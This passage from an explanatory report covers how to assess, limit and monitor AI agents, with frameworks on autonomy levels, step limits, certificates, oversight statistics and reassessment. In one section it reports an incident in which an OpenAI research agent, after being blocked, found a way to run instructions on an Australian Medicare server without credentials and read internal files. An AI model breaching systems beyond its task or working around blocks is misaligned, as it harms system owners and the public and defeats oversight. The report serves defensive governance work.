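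Some researchers would apply the same idea to AI in general. In 2019, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that separate AI services, each built for a bounded task, could together provide a full range of abilities without any single system pursuing broad goals. At the shop, one service might draft replies, another compare couriers' prices and a third flag dangerous products. An assessor could examine each service separately, but she would also have to examine whatever connects them, because a planning program that can call any service in any order may amount to a general agent built from narrow parts.

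Besides limiting agents' actions, Bengio and colleagues suggest restricting their knowledge to one field or preventing them from planning far ahead. They would rather build a "Scientist AI" that doesn't pursue goals but explains what it observes and estimates probabilities. It could also check agents by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking it if the risk is higher than people are willing to accept. In 2025 this was a research plan supported by argument rather than results.

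Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, object specifically to agents that write and run their own code beyond constraints set in advance. They sort systems into five levels by how much the model controls the program around it. At the first level, the model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths in the program. At the third, it picks functions and their inputs, and at the fourth, it decides whether the program continues. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. Developers of systems at the first four levels control what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can cause security breaches that its developers didn't foresee.

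Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit in full autonomy and recommend systems over which people keep some control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching and people discovered the error by comparing warning systems. The argument for keeping people involved is convincing where a mistake could start a war. But their five levels of autonomy combine what an agent can do with how closely people supervise it. An agent that writes code and waits for a person to approve every command isn't "fully autonomous" in any ordinary sense.

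They also observed in early 2025 that technology companies had held back from releasing agents that buy things on their own, because such an agent could drain a bank account. By September of that year, Google had announced a payment protocol for agents. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern explains why such restraint tends not to last. A "tool AI" in this sense only provides information for people to act on, as Google Maps does.

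Gwern's first argument is economic: a person who has to check every step soon becomes the slowest part of the process. If the shop's agent spends two minutes on a complaint and approval takes eight, a model that worked instantly would cut the total only from ten minutes to eight, while a competitor that dropped the approval would finish in two. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the move away from human approval, but expects the pressure to continue. The growing share of action tools in downloads fits that prediction.

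The second argument, about intelligence, is that a system that can act should learn more than one that can't, because it can choose which data to study, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run. An agent can also do anything a tool AI can, by answering questions and taking no other action.

The general agent could behave exactly like the refund agent, but that doesn't help an assessor, because nobody can guarantee that it will. The argument about speed also favours narrow agents in some cases. The refund agent needs nobody's approval, so it would be much faster than a general agent that waits eight minutes for the manager. Gwern makes a strong case against systems that can't act and against having people check every step, but a much weaker one against agents with a short list of actions.

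General agents have advantages. Shavit and colleagues note that an agent that can browse the web and revise its own searches may give more accurate answers, and that agents let one person get far more done. At the shop, an agent with six fixed tools could not help a customer who has moved abroad and needs a kettle with a different plug. For work that a business can describe in advance, narrow agents seem the better choice, because the business gets most of the benefit and can still calculate its worst loss. General agents are most useful in unusual cases, but the manager also has the fewest test results for those cases.

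### Regulating the length of a sequence

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* would turn the maximum number of steps into a legal limit. A developer would submit three things to a regulator:

- a description of the actions the agent may take by itself;
- the longest sequence it may carry out before a person intervenes;
- evidence that shorter sequences are safe.

The proposal is a response to rules based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. That threshold doesn't account for abilities an agent gains by reasoning for longer while in use. Regulators can also observe an agent's actions more directly than its reasoning, and only the actions affect the outside world.

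The shop's general agent would fail the first requirement. Under the proposal, an agent is "not yet fit for deployment" if its possible actions are so open-ended that nobody can ensure each one is safe. Taken literally, this would remove most browser agents from the market. The proposal is meant to slow the spread of autonomous agents, and it focuses on preventing human extinction rather than mistaken purchases.

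The main practical difficulty with limiting the length of an agent's action sequences is deciding what counts as a step. Regulators could ignore the model's internal reasoning and count only actions with outside effects, such as calls to other software. But a program that sends 300 emails might count as one action or as 300. Short sequences can also do serious harm. The agent that published customers' addresses needed only three steps. The proposal leaves open how to make an agent reliably stop at its limit, and it has no solution for separate agents that happen to work towards the same result. Limiting the length of sequences therefore seems more useful as an addition to limits on tools than as a replacement for them.

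### Levels of autonomy and certificates

Feng and colleagues grade agents by the role left to the user. The examples in the last column apply their levels to the shop.

| Level | User's role | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The manager handles the complaint and asks the agent for help when she wants it |
| L2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and she can take over any part |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks for her advice and preferences |
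| L4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or needs her permission |
| L5 | Observer | She can read the log or switch the agent off, but not redirect it |

Using the same model and tools, a developer can build an agent that works at any of these levels of autonomy. Feng and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, treat autonomy as separate from the range of tools an agent can use.

They propose that an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, issue "autonomy certificates". The developer would supply a working copy of the agent and evidence about how it involves its users. The outside body would run its own tests, then certify the highest level of autonomy at which the agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. If any of these changed, the developer would have to renew the certificate.

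A certificate would help the manager choose a product, but it couldn't replace a list of actions. It might establish that an agent asks before doing anything important, but not whether the agent can sign a 24-month contract. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that the difference between levels can be small in practice. An approver who always says yes is effectively an observer, and an L4 agent that can make money as soon as its user clicks "approve" poses similar risks to an L5 agent that needs no click.

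### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some idea of how closely people supervise agents already in use. The researchers took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which other businesses use to build products on its Claude models. The researchers couldn't read the calls for privacy reasons, so Claude rated each call's risk and autonomy in context, on scales from 1 to 10, and judged whether a person was involved.

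About 80 percent of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. In 73 percent, a person appeared to be involved in some way. Only 0.8 percent of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But with a million calls, that still means

$$0.008 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 8{,}000 \text{ apparently irreversible actions.}$$

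The three headline figures don't reveal how many of those 8,000 actions a person approved.

All these figures depend on the judgement of Claude, Anthropic's own model, which also ran the agents it was rating. When the researchers checked some of the ratings, Claude was nearly always right that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported a person's involvement where there was none, so the true share of supervised calls is probably lower than 73 percent. The figures could also make agents look more dangerous than they are, because some of the riskiest calls seem to have been security tests, and a business may check an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

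The shop should expect a much higher share of irreversible actions than 0.8 percent. Nearly half the calls in the sample were for software engineering, where an agent may edit the same file dozens of times and a programmer can usually undo the edits. If the shop's agent makes 20 tool calls for each complaint and one of them sends an email, 5 percent of its actions are irreversible. The study also rated each call separately, so it couldn't detect a harmful sequence made up of steps that are harmless on their own.

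Anthropic also studied Claude Code, its own programming agent, and found that people supervise it differently as they gain experience. New users let it run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic thinks they had moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. It argues against laws that require approval for every action, because these would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits".

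This is a plausible account of programming, where people can test the result before they use it, but Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to check. It is less reassuring for a shop, because nobody can stop an email after the agent has sent it. Anthropic also sells agents, so it benefits if customers find them convenient. On its API, people were involved in 87 percent of calls for the simplest tasks but only 67 percent for the most complex ones, so people seem to supervise less as the work gets harder. The manager can require approval for only the few actions she couldn't undo.

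### What to watch after release

Anthropic recommends that developers monitor agents after release, because tests can't show how people will eventually use them. Its own view is incomplete, since it can't reliably link separate API calls into one job. The manager can see the whole job, and a few things in the log deserve her attention:

- messages to new recipients, new payees and new accounts;
- the total the agent has committed the shop to pay, including future instalments;
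- actions that the software blocked, and what the agent tried next;
- how many requests people approved, and how quickly;
- corrections and complaints from customers and suppliers.

A blocked action is a particularly useful warning because some agents then look for another way in. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then tried a statistics website for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI later explained that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The site was assumed to be read-only because the public uses it only to look up statistics, but the agent read parts of internal program files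 and created a small test file.

The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the case doesn't show how often a commercial agent would do this. But the agent's task was research, and nobody had asked it to attack anything. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports that the company learned of the breach from a wider review of its agents' activity, which it began partly because of the Hugging Face attack.

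| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent got into the website | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff saw the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the weakness in its website | 88 |

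The agency didn't know about the weakness, so it was still there when the agency checked in September. Anyone else who found it could have used it during those 12 weeks. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the agency's own systems had also missed the breach, and that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would examine why.

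Better monitoring might have prevented most of the delay in the first 54 days, but not the 29-day delay between OpenAI's record of the incident and its email. To avoid that second delay, a company needs to decide in advance whom to tell and how soon. The manager could keep phone numbers for contacts at the supplier, the courier and the bank, and promise to call within a day if the agent does something that affects them. An email to a general inbox may go unread, as OpenAI's did for almost 36 hours.

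### When to assess the agent again

Any change to the agent may invalidate the manager's first assessment. Feng and colleagues would allow a quicker review for minor changes, but a change that takes little effort isn't necessarily minor. Saving the payroll login in the agent's browser takes ten seconds and lets the agent see every employee's salary.

| Change | What may be different | What to do again |
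|---|---|---|
| New tool | Direct actions, and how they combine with the old ones | The list of actions and the limits |
| New login, key or card | What the existing tools can reach | The list of indirect actions and the worst loss |
| New model | Skill and disposition | The behaviour tests, counting from zero |
| New instructions | Disposition | The behaviour tests |
| New kind of work | Who could be harmed, and which laws apply | The legal review and the relevant tests |
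| Higher cap or fewer approvals | How far a mistake can go | The worst loss and the acceptable failure rate |
| An action nobody expected | Whether the original list was wrong | The part of the assessment that missed it |

The manager controls most of these changes, but the provider may replace the model without asking her. She should find out whether she can stay on a fixed version and how much notice she will get before the provider retires it. She can keep 20 old complaints as a standard test and run them every Monday in the simulated shop. If the agent starts ordering two kettles instead of one, she can switch it off before the real complaints arrive.
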